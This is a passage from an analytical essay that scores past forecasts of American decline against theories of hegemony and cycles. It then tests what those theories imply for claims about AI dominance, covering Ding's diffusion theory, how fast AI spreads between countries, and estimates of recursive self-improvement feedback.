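Seven of these forecasts had dates that have now passed. Four were wrong, two were partly right and one was about right. The CIA estimated that by 1980 the Soviet Union was spending about 50 percent more than the United States on its forces, not twice as much. The Soviet Union also overtook the United States in land-based long-range missiles around 1970, although the Americans kept their lead in warheads and bombers. Joffe includes Nixon's speech in his history of false alarms, even though its one dated claim held up.

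The 2008 intelligence forecast correctly predicted that China would gain ground, but no third country came close to either China or the United States. A 2009 essay in The American Interest was more accurate, predicting something closer to a return to bipolarity, with the United States ahead of China and both far ahead of everyone else.

In *The Coming War with Japan*, Friedman and LeBard expected the US-Japan alliance to break up once the Soviet threat that held it together had gone, and Japan to rearm because the US Navy controlled its supply routes. The book was not really about American decline. Its reasoning is close to the security version of hegemonic stability theory.

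The scores do not show how often forecasts of decline are wrong in general, because Joffe and others chose forecasts that made a good story. Forecasts of American strength have a poor record too. In 1998 the economist Rudi Dornbusch declared that the American expansion "will run forever", but a recession began in 2001. Paul Kennedy wrote in February 2002 that no lead in power like America's had ever existed. The columnist Charles Krauthammer had announced America's "unipolar moment" in 1990, but by the end of 2006, with the occupation of Iraq going badly, he thought the country was past its peak.

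### Which forecasts test a theory?

Most forecasters of American decline extrapolated from recent events, so their failures are evidence against extrapolation, not against Modelski's or Gilpin's theories. Cycle theorists have published dates for the next succession, but those dates have not yet passed. Other theorists avoid giving dates. *U.S. Hegemony (2025)*, a paper in the world-systems tradition, calls its own discussion of the future a venture into "the murky realm of speculation".

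Apart from the forecasts of economic closure, Kindleberger's remark about the dollar comes closest to a test of hegemonic stability theory. The dollar still makes up more than half of the foreign currency reserves that governments disclose. As with open trade, either the theory or the belief that American dominance had ended may be wrong. A currency may also keep its position simply because everyone else uses it, whatever happens to the country that issues it.

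Paul Kennedy's book contains more theory than the others. Huntington, whom Lind quotes, broke the declinist case into three propositions: the United States is declining economically, economic power is the central element of national strength, and military spending is the main cause of the decline. The third proposition has held up worst. American military spending fell from about 6 per cent of output in the mid-1980s to about 3 per cent at the end of the 1990s, yet the American share of world output, adjusted for price differences, has kept falling because poorer countries grew faster.

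The general idea of overstretch held up better. By most Western estimates, the Soviet Union was spending 15 per cent or more of a much smaller output on its forces, and it collapsed four years after Kennedy's book appeared. Joffe concludes that Kennedy got "almost everything right except the name of the loser". Kennedy had seen both superpowers declining but, on Joffe's reading, thought the United States was declining faster.

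Kennedy never said how much military spending is too much, or how soon the damage should appear, so his theory can be made to fit almost any outcome and is little help in predicting which one will occur. One reply to him in the New Statesman expressed confidence that whatever happened next would "loosely fit within the rubric of Kennedy's book".

### Relative and absolute decline

A country declines absolutely when it can produce or do less than before, and relatively when others grow faster. American output per person has more than tripled since 1957, so the economy as a whole has not declined absolutely. Manufacturing is a partial exception. Its output more than doubled between 1975 and 2000, according to *Histories of Decline*, then slipped slightly over the next 25 years.

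Joffe argues that even the relative decline is mostly an illusion created by starting in 1945, when America produced half the world's output and its rivals were in ruins. He puts the American share of world output at 27 per cent in 1950, and about the same in the 1970s and forty years later. These figures seem to mix two measures. The one for 1950 matches Angus Maddison's estimate at purchasing power parity, but in Maddison's series the share then fell to 22 per cent in 1973 and 19 per cent in 2008. Even at exchange rates, the American share of the rich countries' output fell steeply between 1953 and 1975, well after those countries had started to recover.

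The two measures now rank the countries differently. The 2026 shares below come from the IMF's October 2025 projections. Kovalenko's *World's largest economies in 2026 ranked by GDP* gives the totals at market prices, and Yuz.uz gives them at purchasing power parity.

| Percentage of world output, 2026 | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| At market prices | 25.7 | 16.7 |
| At purchasing power | 14.5 | 19.9 |

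GDP at market prices is the better guide to what a country can buy, lend or threaten to withhold abroad, while GDP at purchasing power parity is better for what it buys at home, such as soldiers' labour or ships from its own yards. China overtook the United States at purchasing power parity in 2014. Joffe mentions forecasters who expected China to be far ahead by 2025. It was well ahead at purchasing power parity that year, but its economy was still about a third smaller at market prices.

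The American share of world output at market prices is close to what it was in 1980. If declinism means that the United States would lose first place by that measure, it has been wrong for nearly seventy years. The more cautious claim that other countries would catch up has been much more accurate.

### Growth rates that did not last

The most common error was to assume that a rival would keep growing as fast as it had in recent years. A poor country can grow quickly by copying foreign technology and moving workers from farms into factories, but it slows down as these opportunities run out. Suppose a rival is half the leader's size and gains 6 per cent on the leader each year. At that pace, it catches up in 12 years. If its growth advantage shrinks by a tenth each year, it levels off at about 90 per cent of the leader's size.

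Japan's growth fell from over 10 per cent a year at the start of the 1970s to under 3 per cent by the end. It recovered to 6.5 per cent in 1988 and then dropped below 1 per cent in 1992, the year Michael Crichton published *Rising Sun*, a bestselling thriller about Japanese power. Exchange rates made Japan's rise look faster than it was. At market exchange rates, its economy went from a third the size of America's in 1985 to almost three-quarters in 1995, largely because the yen more than doubled against the dollar.

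Forecasts for China have also moved with its latest growth figures. Goldman Sachs first predicted that China's economy would overtake that of the United States around 2040, then brought the date forward to 2027, and in 2022 pushed it back to about 2035. Statistics Times' *Projected World GDP Ranking* (2026) gives IMF growth projections for 2026 of 4.16 per cent for China and 2.10 per cent for the United States. If that gap and relative prices stayed constant, China would overtake at market prices in about 2047. If the gap halved, overtaking would take more than 40 years.

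### Gross output and net resources

Forecasters also tended to count everything a rival produced and ignore what it had to spend on its own people. The political scientist Michael Beckley argued in 2018 that power depends on net resources, meaning what remains after a country has fed, policed and protected its population and kept its economy running. A poor, populous country can have a huge economy and little to spare. China, for example, probably had the world's largest economy when Britain defeated it in the first Opium War.

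Nobody has consistent records of these costs over long periods, so Beckley approximates net resources by multiplying a country's output by its output per person. For 2026, taking the IMF's totals at purchasing power and populations of about 345 million and 1.4 billion, the calculation is:

| | Output, $ trillion | Output per person, $ thousand | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 31.8 | 92 | 2,930 |
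| China | 43.5 | 31 | 1,350 |

China's economy is 37 per cent larger than America's by this measure of output, but its score is 46 per cent of America's.

The method corrects a real mistake but is crude. At market prices, it would have put Japan ahead of the United States in 1995, because the strong yen raised both numbers being multiplied. It also leaves out how a government uses its resources. A state that channels savings into shipyards and missiles may get more military power from the same net resources than one that spends them on private consumption.

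Other simple counts can mislead in the same way. Lind recalls an American report that compared 70,000 engineering graduates a year in the United States with more than 600,000 in China. Later reports cut the Chinese number sharply because many of those graduates would have counted as technicians in the United States.

### Forecasts without dates

Vague forecasts survive because nobody can say when they have failed. Joffe remarks that if disaster does not arrive today, the prophet can expect it tomorrow. *The Canard of Decline* (The American Interest, 2013) describes declinism as a story "impervious to empirical validation". That description fits Steinbrück's warning and much of the journalism, but not a claim that Japanese output would match America's by 1985, which could be tested.

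Many forecasters had little reason to be precise. John F. Kennedy and Reagan described a country in danger and offered to rescue it. Joffe suggests that Nixon instead wanted to prepare voters for compromise with the Soviet Union and China by making the United States look weaker than it was. Someone who predicts decline in order to change a policy also has no need to wait and see whether the prediction comes true.

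### Can a warning prevent the decline it predicts?

Huntington thought the declinists were wrong but useful. He wrote that they "play an indispensable role in preventing what they are predicting", because Americans who fear decline will act to stop it. If a forecast of decline fails because Americans heeded it, the failure does not show that the forecaster was mistaken.

This makes the record hard to judge, because when decline does not come, the forecasters' warning may have prevented it. To tell a useful warning from a false alarm, a researcher would have to show that the danger was real and that the warning led to a policy that removed it.

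The Sputnik scare meets only part of this standard. In 1958 Congress created NASA and funded science education, and growth was much faster in the 1960s. But the missile gap had never existed, so no policy could have closed it. The alarm of the late 1970s helped Reagan cut taxes and rearm, which the 2009 essay in The American Interest treats as a classic case of Huntington's thesis. But the Soviet Union also suffered from a collapse in the price of oil, its main export, and Joffe considers that collapse the trigger for its fall.

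The Japanese case fits worse. Huntington thought the real danger was excessive consumption, which took 78 per cent of American output compared with 67 per cent in Japan. Americans ignored the warning and did not cut back, yet their economy boomed in the 1990s while Japan's stagnated.

Huntington also made renewal depend on the openness of American politics and the competitiveness of the economy. *Histories of Decline* quotes him on this and argues that both are now in doubt. These conditions make his claim easier to test, because a country that had lost both should fail to recover however worried its citizens were. Without them, the claim encourages complacency. In a 2014 speech, Tom Donilon, President Obama's former national security adviser, quoted Huntington to argue that recurring fears of decline help to drive American renewal. Aysha (2003), in *Huntington's Shift to the Declinist Camp*,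 argued that Huntington himself had later joined the declinists he had once criticised.

### Why past failures do not settle the matter

A forecast of decline can be right but early. Rudyard Kipling wrote his poem about the passing of the British Empire in 1897, when British power was at its height, and Joffe judges that Kipling was only about 20 years too early. *How Hegemony Ends* concedes that predictions of American decline have been "consistently wrong" but argues that the unravelling may now be real.

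Seven decades without a change of leader are also a short record. If the chance of losing first place had been the same in every decade, this record would rule out only chances above about 35 per cent a decade, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. The failed forecasts add no further evidence. If commentators warn of decline every ten years whatever is happening, a new warning is not evidence for or against decline.

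China is also a different kind of rival. The table compares it with Japan at its strongest. The Japanese figures are rounded.

| Rival's size as a percentage of the United States | Japan | China, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Output at market prices | 73 (1995) | 65 |
| Output at purchasing power | about 40 (1991) | 137 |
| Beckley's measure, at purchasing power | about 35 (1991) | 46 |

Japan's economy came closer to America's in size than China's does now only at market prices, when the yen was at its peak. Japan also had half America's population and depended on American forces for its defence. In a 2023 essay that Bunk reprints in part, Paul Kennedy adds that China, unlike the late Soviet Union, is not starving its industry to pay for its armed forces. In *The future of American power*, he thinks a rival "as big as itself" could be the greatest challenge the United States ever faces. An older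 objection to his comparison of America with Britain has also weakened. Britain before 1914 had faced a strong Germany, whereas the Soviet Union was in steep decline when American Heritage interviewed the political scientist Joseph Nye about the comparison.

Beckley (2025), in *The Stagnant Order and the End of Rising Powers*, argues instead that no country is now rising fast enough to overturn the balance of power, and that China is already slowing as its population shrinks. If he is right, theories in which a rising challenger displaces a declining leader currently have no such challenger. But China could stop gaining on the United States and still remain far larger than any previous US rival.

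### The debate of 2025 and 2026

The latest wave of forecasts is more about how the United States uses its power than how much it has. Nye argued in 2015 that the American century was not over, and a review by TRENDS Research & Advisory ten years later found him largely right. But Keohane (2016), in *Populism and the American Century*, predicted just after Donald Trump's first election that the American century would soon end.

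In *The End of the Long American Century*, published in *Foreign Affairs*, Keohane and Nye (2025) accept that trade deficits give the United States bargaining power. China sells the United States about three times as much as it buys, so China has more to lose from a tariff and fewer imports to tax in return. But they argue that Trump was wasting another source of power, the willingness of other countries to follow the United States without threats. They expect allies that see it as an unreliable bully to give in for now and reduce their dependence when they can.

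Keohane and Nye still describe the United States as the world's most powerful country, and their forecast applies only if Trump's policies continue. They give one measure others could use to check it. In a 2024 Gallup survey of 133 countries, the United States was more popular than China in 81 and less popular in 52. Nye (2025) wrote in March that nobody might know before 2029 whether this was lasting decline or another temporary dip.

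The 2026 war with Iran brought the argument to the political right. In his May 2026 *New York Times* column, *America Is Officially an Empire in Decline*, Caldwell returned to the overstretch argument. He reported that the United States had used 1,100 long-range stealth cruise missiles meant for possible wars in Asia, leaving 1,500. It had also fired about 1,000 Tomahawk missiles, ten times what it buys in an average year. He compared the country with Britain a century ago, which was losing its industry and depended on Germany, its main rival, for industrial technology.

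Caldwell's figures show that the United States could not easily fight two large wars at once. But a country can rebuild its missile stocks in a few years if it chooses to pay, so a shortage is weaker evidence of long-term decline than a falling share of world output. His best point is that Britain chose to give up most of its empire rather than try to hold what it could no longer afford. He had hoped that Trump would retreat in the same way. Heer (2026), in *Trump's Smartest Supporters Know the Iran War Is a Disaster*, agreed with him about the war but thought an orderly retreat was a fantasy.

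*Histories of Decline*, which came out a month later, argues that Huntington's remedy has stopped working because politicians of both parties now use fear of decline to justify protectionism and repression, which damage the open politics and competitive economy that renewal requires. The essay does not conclude that China will take over. The United States made 85 per cent of the world's cars in the 1920s but did not build a world order until after the Depression and the Second World War, and China has yet to develop an ideology with worldwide appeal. A weaker United States might therefore remain the strongest of several powers without other countries accepting its leadership. An introduction to the same issue of Phenomenal World describes the American empire as "in free fall, but also hanging steady", a description that neither continued American primacy nor its collapse could disprove.

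## What do arguments about AI dominance take from these theories?

People who argue about AI dominance draw on four inferences from theories of cycles and hegemony: that AI has arrived late in America's cycle, so a change of leader is due; that whichever country controls the leading industry will dominate; that a dominant AI power would supply order; or that every leader has declined, so an AI leader will too unless AI breaks the pattern. The historical record does not establish any of these claims. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding made the most direct test, of the claim about leading industries, and found that countries gained more from spreading a new technology through their economies than from inventing it. But in all of Ding's cases, people did the research. If AI systems come to do most of it, one country might outgrow the rest, though a September 2026 estimate suggests that the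 feedback from AI doing research is still too weak to sustain itself.

### Is a transition due?

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Limits of Accumulation*, Timcke (2026) treats the boom in AI investment as a symptom of late American hegemony. He builds on the sociologist Giovanni Arrighi, who saw Dutch, British and American leadership each pass from a stage of growing production and trade to a stage of financial expansion. In Arrighi's account, investors turn to finance when the leader's main industries run out of profitable uses for new capital, and this turn marks the late stage of its hegemony. By Timcke's figures, private AI investment in the United States reached $285.9 billion in 2025, more than 23 times China's. He argues that AI companies still lose money and that their valuations depend on profits not yet earned.

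AI has features of both of Arrighi's stages because data centres are productive investment. Timcke finds neither a confident renewal nor a clear transition, and he does not say that a successor is about to take over.

Heavy spending before profits arrive is also normal in a young industry. Many British investors lost their money in the railway boom of the 1840s, more than 30 years before Britain's relative position peaked by Krasner's measures. A speculative boom, like Patel and colleagues' 13 markers, is evidence of decline only if it is rarer in rising leaders than in declining ones. Timcke's evidence of fragile revenue may also soon be out of date, since he reports that annual recurring revenue at Anthropic, one of the largest AI companies, had reached $47 billion by mid-2026. To make his reading testable, he would have to say how long AI companies must lose money before the boom counts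 as financial expansion, and how long they must be profitable before it counts as renewal.

Modelski's dates put the United States in the last phase before a new contest for leadership. But a transition can be "due" only if the cycle has a fairly fixed length, and Silverberg found no sign of one. Modelski's theory also allows a leader to win a second term by leading the next cluster of industries, as Britain did with cotton and iron. An American lead in AI would then point to renewal, so the rise of AI at this point in the cycle can support a forecast of either transition or renewal.

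### Does the leading industry make the leader?

The usual statement of this inference comes from the political scientist Daniel Drezner, who wrote in 2001 that great powers had become hegemons through a "near-monopoly on innovation in leading sectors". A review in The Republic of Ding's work quotes the sentence as the standard view. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 similarly states that the country with the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and collect the economic and military benefits. But the plan also calls for American organisations to adopt AI faster, so it does not rely on invention alone.

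Ding first set out the rival view in his doctoral thesis, *The Rise and Fall of Great Technologies and Powers* (Ding 2021), which became the book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). He argues that general-purpose technologies, such as steam power or electricity, shift power through diffusion, meaning their spread through the whole economy. These technologies keep improving, have uses in most industries, and make other inventions more valuable. According to Good Authority's *Who will win the AI race?* (2025), the book has attracted attention from Microsoft and the former British prime minister Rishi Sunak.

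The two theories make different predictions about each industrial revolution:

| | Leading-sector theory | Diffusion theory |
|---|---|---|
| When the technology shifts power | soon after the invention | decades later |
| Source of the advantage | monopoly profits from innovating first | wider and faster adoption |
| Where growth appears | a few new industries | most of the economy |
| What the country needs | top scientists and research funding | a broad supply of engineers |

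According to leading-sector theory, Britain should have pulled ahead in the first industrial revolution (about 1780 to 1840) soon after inventions such as the spinning jenny and the water frame. Ding finds that productivity and industrial output began to rise steeply only decades later. He gives less weight to profits from cotton than to the spread of iron, machinery and the factory system across many industries. Britain had many mechanics who could install and adapt these machines, and they were trained partly through night lectures at mechanics' institutes.

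The second industrial revolution, from 1870 to 1914, shows the difference between inventing and adopting more clearly. Germany had the most celebrated chemists, but the United States applied basic chemical processes across more industries. It also spread machine tools and interchangeable parts through its factories. Ding credits this slow spread, and the training of ordinary mechanical engineers, with raising American productivity above Britain's.

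The third revolution, in computing, is his most useful case because the expected change of leader did not happen. Japan's leading sectors grew faster than America's between 1960 and 1990, and its companies excelled in semiconductors and consumer electronics. Leading-sector theory therefore implied that Japan would overtake the United States. But American businesses put computers to wider use, helped by a larger pool of software engineers, and the gap in computer use widened during the 1990s. Japan stopped catching up on output per head and productivity.

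A statistical chapter in Ding's book tests whether countries that train more people in software engineering use computers more widely. In *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, a review roundtable in the journal Asia Policy (Drezner, Wei and colleagues 2025), Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen say the larger sample helps to show whether the theory holds beyond the great powers. But the chapter tests only the link from skills to diffusion. The evidence that diffusion leads to world economic leadership still comes from three historical cases, and adding more countries cannot help much because few have ever been candidates for the lead.

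### Ding's critics

Drezner also took part in the roundtable, and he now agrees with Ding that scholars have paid too much attention to leading sectors, so he no longer fully supports the standard statement, which he wrote. His main objection to Ding is that a general-purpose technology can be identified only after it has spread. If green energy turned out to have wider uses than AI, a country preparing for AI would have trained the wrong people. Ding answers that researchers can measure how general a technology is in advance by counting how many patent fields use its vocabulary. That would improve on hindsight if the count, applied to patents from 1880 or 1970, picked out the technologies that later transformed the economy.

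Drezner also complains that the long delay between invention and payoff gives politicians little reason to act. The delay makes the theory harder to test too, since a supporter can always say that the payoff is still to come. But Ding told The GW Hatchet, his university's student newspaper, that significant productivity gains from AI should not appear before 2030. A large surge in national productivity before then would count against him, though he would need to say how large.

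Wei and Solingen object that Ding does not specify which training systems work, and seems to identify the good ones from their results. Ding concedes that these systems take different forms, from mechanics' institutes in one century to computer science degrees in another, but says their function is constant. This leaves room for something like post hoc dating, because a historian who knows which country won can usually find a school or college that helped. Wei and Solingen also want him to consider other states, which may share technology or block it. The United States let technology flow to China for decades before it began to restrict the flow.

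The historian Victor Seow asks who decides what counts as successful adoption. This matters for AI because a company may report that it "uses AI" whether a few employees consult a chatbot or it has reorganised its work around AI.

The political scientist David Kang thinks Japan was too small to overtake the United States. He compares 130 million Japanese with 350 million Americans in the 1990s, and concludes that Japan would have needed three times America's output per head. His American figure is about 100 million too high for 1990, but even with the correct figure Japan would have needed about twice America's output per head, which was out of reach. Ding replies that Japan was a real challenger, with 71 per cent of American output and about 85 per cent of American output per head. These figures cannot come from the same measure, since a country with half the population and 85 per cent of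 the output per head produces only a little over 40 per cent as much. The 71 per cent reflects the strong yen. At purchasing power parity, Japan's output was never close to America's, so its failure to overtake is weaker evidence for Ding than it first appears.

Supporters of the breakthrough view also cite Japan. An article in China Leadership Monitor describes analysts who think Japan failed because it could not make radical breakthroughs in computing, and who expect China to fail in AI for the same reason. Japan's failed challenge therefore has at least three explanations: too little diffusion, too few breakthroughs and too few people.

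What the German case shows depends on how one defines success. Ding's thesis describes its second case as America and Germany overtaking Britain, while in the book, as Seow summarises it, Germany's chemical industry did not bring leadership in productivity. Both statements may be true, but if overtaking Britain counts as success, Germany succeeded with the kind of industry that leading-sector theory favours, and the case no longer clearly supports Ding's argument.

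With so few cases, Ding has done more to weaken the leading-sector theory than to establish his own. One well-documented country that led the new industries and still fell behind is enough to show that leading them does not guarantee success. But a theory that fits three cases out of three could still hold less than half the time. In a podcast from ECIPE (2025), a Brussels think tank, Ding said that the book explains how technology helped Britain lead in productivity, but is not a complete account of its rise. Productivity leadership does not lead directly to hegemony, since the United States had the world's largest economy for decades before it took charge of the international order in 1945.

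### Power transition theory

Power transition theory, which the political scientist A. F. K. Organski proposed in 1958, holds that war is most likely when a dissatisfied challenger catches up with the dominant state. In this theory, a state's power depends on its population, its economic productivity and its government's capacity to draw on both. *An Exploration of AI and Power Transition Theory* (2026), a preprint on the American Political Science Association's server, argues that this older theory can already account for AI. Scholars usually treat AI as a single weapon or industry, the preprint argues, but it may change all three sources of power.

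This is a good reason to use the theory to organise a comparison. Suppose AI systems added the equivalent of 200 million workers to each country. The American workforce of about 170 million would more than double, while China's, at about 740 million, would grow by a little over a quarter. China's population advantage would shrink, even though both countries gained the same amount. The theory also sets no fixed timetable, so the tests that found no regular cycle do not count against it.

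But the preprint's argument is conceptual, and a forecast would need numbers. AI could help a government collect taxes or shrink the wages it taxes. It could benefit a large country, which has many workers to assist, or a rich one, which has more computers. Unless the theory's supporters say which effects will be larger, they can explain an American lead, a Chinese lead or continued parity equally well.

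### Would a dominant AI power supply order?

Few writers on AI argue outright that one dominant country would provide order for everyone. The AI Action Plan comes fairly close. It proposes exporting American chips, models and standards to countries willing to join an American "AI alliance". Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had sketched a broader version in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. In it, a coalition of democracies would use its lead in AI to gain military superiority, and would offer other countries a share of the benefits in return for their support.

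In both proposals, the leaders decide who gets access. By Snidal's reasoning, this makes AI access a club good rather than a public good, so a group of mid-sized producers could provide it without a hegemon. The leaders can also use access as a bargaining tool, which fits Conybeare's account of a dominant state exploiting weaker ones at least as well as Kindleberger's account of a stabilising one.

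Some benefits would be harder to restrict. If one country could stop a dangerous AI-designed virus or cyberattack from spreading, people everywhere would gain, whether or not their governments had paid. Such an emergency might require a few large contributions at short notice, as a financial panic does, so Kindleberger's argument is stronger here. But the leading country would have to be willing to pay, and the United States was not in the early 1930s.

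The size of the lead matters as well. In the security version of hegemonic stability theory, a dominant state lets others gain because they cannot catch up soon. A state that is only months ahead has an incentive to hold others back, and since 2022 the United States has restricted exports of advanced chips to China. Timcke cites such controls as a break with the open economy that America once promoted. Supporting this inference would require an example of an AI leader that made a real sacrifice to help countries outside its alliance.

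### How fast is AI spreading?

A monopoly on AI would last only if other countries were slow to copy it. Older technologies did spread slowly. *How do new technologies diffuse*, a working paper from the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), estimates an average adoption lag of 41 years for 31 technologies in 139 countries over two centuries. The lags have shortened, especially in developing countries, but those countries still use the technologies only about half as intensively as rich ones. A longer WIPO report with the same title, *How do new technologies diffuse?*, uses patent citations to show that the gap between domestic and cross-border knowledge flows has narrowed. Countries still differ in how well they identify and adapt inventions from abroad.

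AI models have spread far faster than that average. The research group Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that open models, which anyone can download, lag about four months behind the best closed ones. Programmers also adopted AI quickly. *Who is using AI to code?* (2025) estimated AI's share of new code from programmers' contributions, which it linked to their locations. In the United States the share rose from nothing in 2020 to about 30 per cent at the end of 2024. It was between 12 and 24 per cent in Germany, France, India, Russia and China. In Complexity Science Hub's *AI is already writing almost one third of new software code*, Johannes Wachs, one of the researchers, said that newer Chinese models such as DeepSeek could soon close the gap.

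Businesses as a whole have adopted AI more slowly. The share of American firms using AI rose from 18 to 22 per cent in eight months, according to Census Bureau survey data reported by the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis in August 2026. In another survey, of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten said that AI had not affected productivity or employment at their firms over the past three years.

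If models reach other countries within months, an inventor will struggle to collect monopoly profits for long, which counts against the leading-sector argument. If firms take years to change how they work, Ding seems right to expect the gains to come late. The American lead in programming also fits his view that the United States is better placed to spread AI, but the data end before the current generation of coding agents.

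A rival cannot catch up just by downloading a model, because running it for millions of users takes many computers. Timcke counts nearly 5,500 data centres in the United States, far more than in any other country. The gap in efficiency can also grow while the rival stays four months behind. If the leader's algorithms become three times as efficient every year, the rival's are about 70 per cent as efficient as the leader's. If the leader's become ten times as efficient every year, the rival's are 46 per cent as efficient.

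### Could AI research let one country pull away?

Tom Davidson, a researcher at the think tank Forethought, asked in a 2025 essay whether one country could outgrow the rest of the world. If growth speeds up as an economy gets larger, the leading country can pull further ahead without attacking anyone. AI might produce such growth by doing the research that improves AI. In early 2026, Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* claimed that the main American labs had begun to automate much of their research. It predicted that each lab's effective workforce would grow from thousands to hundreds of thousands, most of them AI systems. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a similar change at the company, where people once wrote all the code and agents can now write entire files.

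More AI workers do not by themselves make progress accelerate for long. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, worked out how strong the feedback would have to be. They ask whether AI can keep speeding up its own progress if the number of human researchers and the supply of computers stay fixed. The answer depends on three quantities multiplied together:

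- **The return to research.** Algorithmic efficiency, or how little computing a model needs to reach a given level, has roughly tripled every year. So has research effort. A 1 per cent rise in effort therefore eventually raises efficiency by about 1 per cent, which gives a value of 1.
- **The effect on capabilities.** They measure capabilities with an index from Epoch AI that combines many tests. The estimated value is 6.5, which means that doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points.
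- **The effect on research.** They estimate that each extra point has raised research productivity by about 9 per cent since coding agents appeared, a value of 0.09.

Progress keeps accelerating if the product is greater than 1. Here it is

1 × 6.5 × 0.09 ≈ 0.59

With the first two values fixed, the feedback would sustain itself only if each point raised research productivity by 1/6.5, or about 15 per cent.

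With a product of 0.59, the gains from a discovery shrink each round. Suppose a discovery doubles algorithmic efficiency. Better AI then raises research effort by 50 per cent, which eventually makes the algorithms another 50 per cent more efficient. The next round adds about 27 per cent and the one after about 15 per cent. In total, efficiency rises about fivefold before the effect runs out. If the product were 1, every doubling would lead to another.

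The threshold also matters for competition between countries. If two countries have equal numbers of researchers and computers but unequal algorithms, and neither copies the other, the country that is behind improves faster below the threshold, because the leader already faces harder problems. Above the threshold, the leader improves faster and the gap widens. A country with more computers or people could pull ahead in either case.

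The estimate is uncertain enough that the answer could change. Cunningham and colleagues list several estimates of algorithmic progress, from about threefold to tenfold a year. They also note that research effort may now be growing much faster than before, since OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing used for internal coding rose a hundredfold in six months. The table shows how the threshold moves if everything else stays the same. The fivefold figure is only an illustration.

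| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | Yearly growth in research effort | Gain needed per index point |
|---|---|---|
| threefold | threefold | 15 per cent |
| threefold | fivefold | 23 per cent |
| tenfold | threefold | 7 per cent |

On the last row, the estimated 9 per cent would already be enough. That row may exaggerate the danger, because if efficiency has grown so fast, each gain has probably added less to capabilities than the calculation assumes. The 9 per cent is also rough, because it relies on varying reports of how much AI helps engineers: 1.4 to 2 times in one survey of technical workers and about 4 times at Anthropic. Cunningham and colleagues think the feedback has been getting stronger. In a note on an earlier version of the paper, METR's *Economics of recursive self improvement* (2026), two of its authors call the calibration a loose first draft and say that they cannot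 rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

They also describe how an acceleration could stop. Suppose training a model involves two processes that use equal amounts of computing, and AI can improve only one. Even if that process came to need no computing at all, total efficiency would only double. Research may also run short of data, computers for experiments, or human judgement about which ideas to try. And AI might become excellent at improving algorithms, where results are easy to check, without getting much better at the work that most of the economy needs. A country could then lead by a wide margin in AI research but gain much less in economic output.

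Revenue creates another feedback loop, because better AI earns more money to spend on the chips and data that improve it. The loop depends on customers finding uses for AI across the economy, so the diffusion Ding describes could help determine how far a leader in AI research can get ahead.

### Are past leaders a fair comparison?

The evidence that every leader declines is weaker than it seems. On Modelski's list, only Portugal, the Netherlands and Britain have lost the lead, and the fourth leader, the United States, still holds it. The first three led for about 64, 79 and 200 years, if we count from the end of the war that brought each to power and treat Britain's two terms as one. An AI leader that stayed on top for two centuries would still fit the pattern. Patel and colleagues' 29 empires add little evidence, because they chose only empires that had ended.

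The reasons past leaders declined are a better guide to AI dominance than the number that declined. Rasler and Thompson blame rivals that copy new industries and firms that cling to old ones, while Gilpin blames the rising cost of defending a leading position. Copying still erodes an AI leader's advantage, as the four-month lag of open models shows. The cost of defence might not rise in the same way if AI made weapons and soldiers much cheaper, though rivals with similar AI would benefit too. Past leaders remain a reasonable comparison if these pressures persist, but would not be if AI research sped up so much that no rival could copy the leader's advances in time.

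Wei and Solingen ask in the Asia Policy roundtable whether AI is a special case, because it replaces workers and might drive its own diffusion. Ding's theory depends on a shortage of people with the right skills. If AI could supply those skills, a country with few engineers might adopt it almost as fast as one with many. That would remove one of Ding's reasons for expecting the United States to do well and make the supply of computers more important.

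Self-improvement predates AI. Factories used machine tools to make better machine tools, and engineers used computers to design faster computers. But Cunningham and colleagues report that in industries from farming to semiconductors, a 1 per cent advance in technology has produced well under 1 per cent more new ideas, so progress continued only because companies kept adding researchers. AI would differ from these industries in degree, and researchers can measure the difference as it develops.

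Even a short burst of acceleration could matter if the leader used it to gain a lasting military advantage. Portugal, the Netherlands and Britain never had such an opportunity, so their histories cannot show how likely a leader would be to take it or how long the advantage would last.
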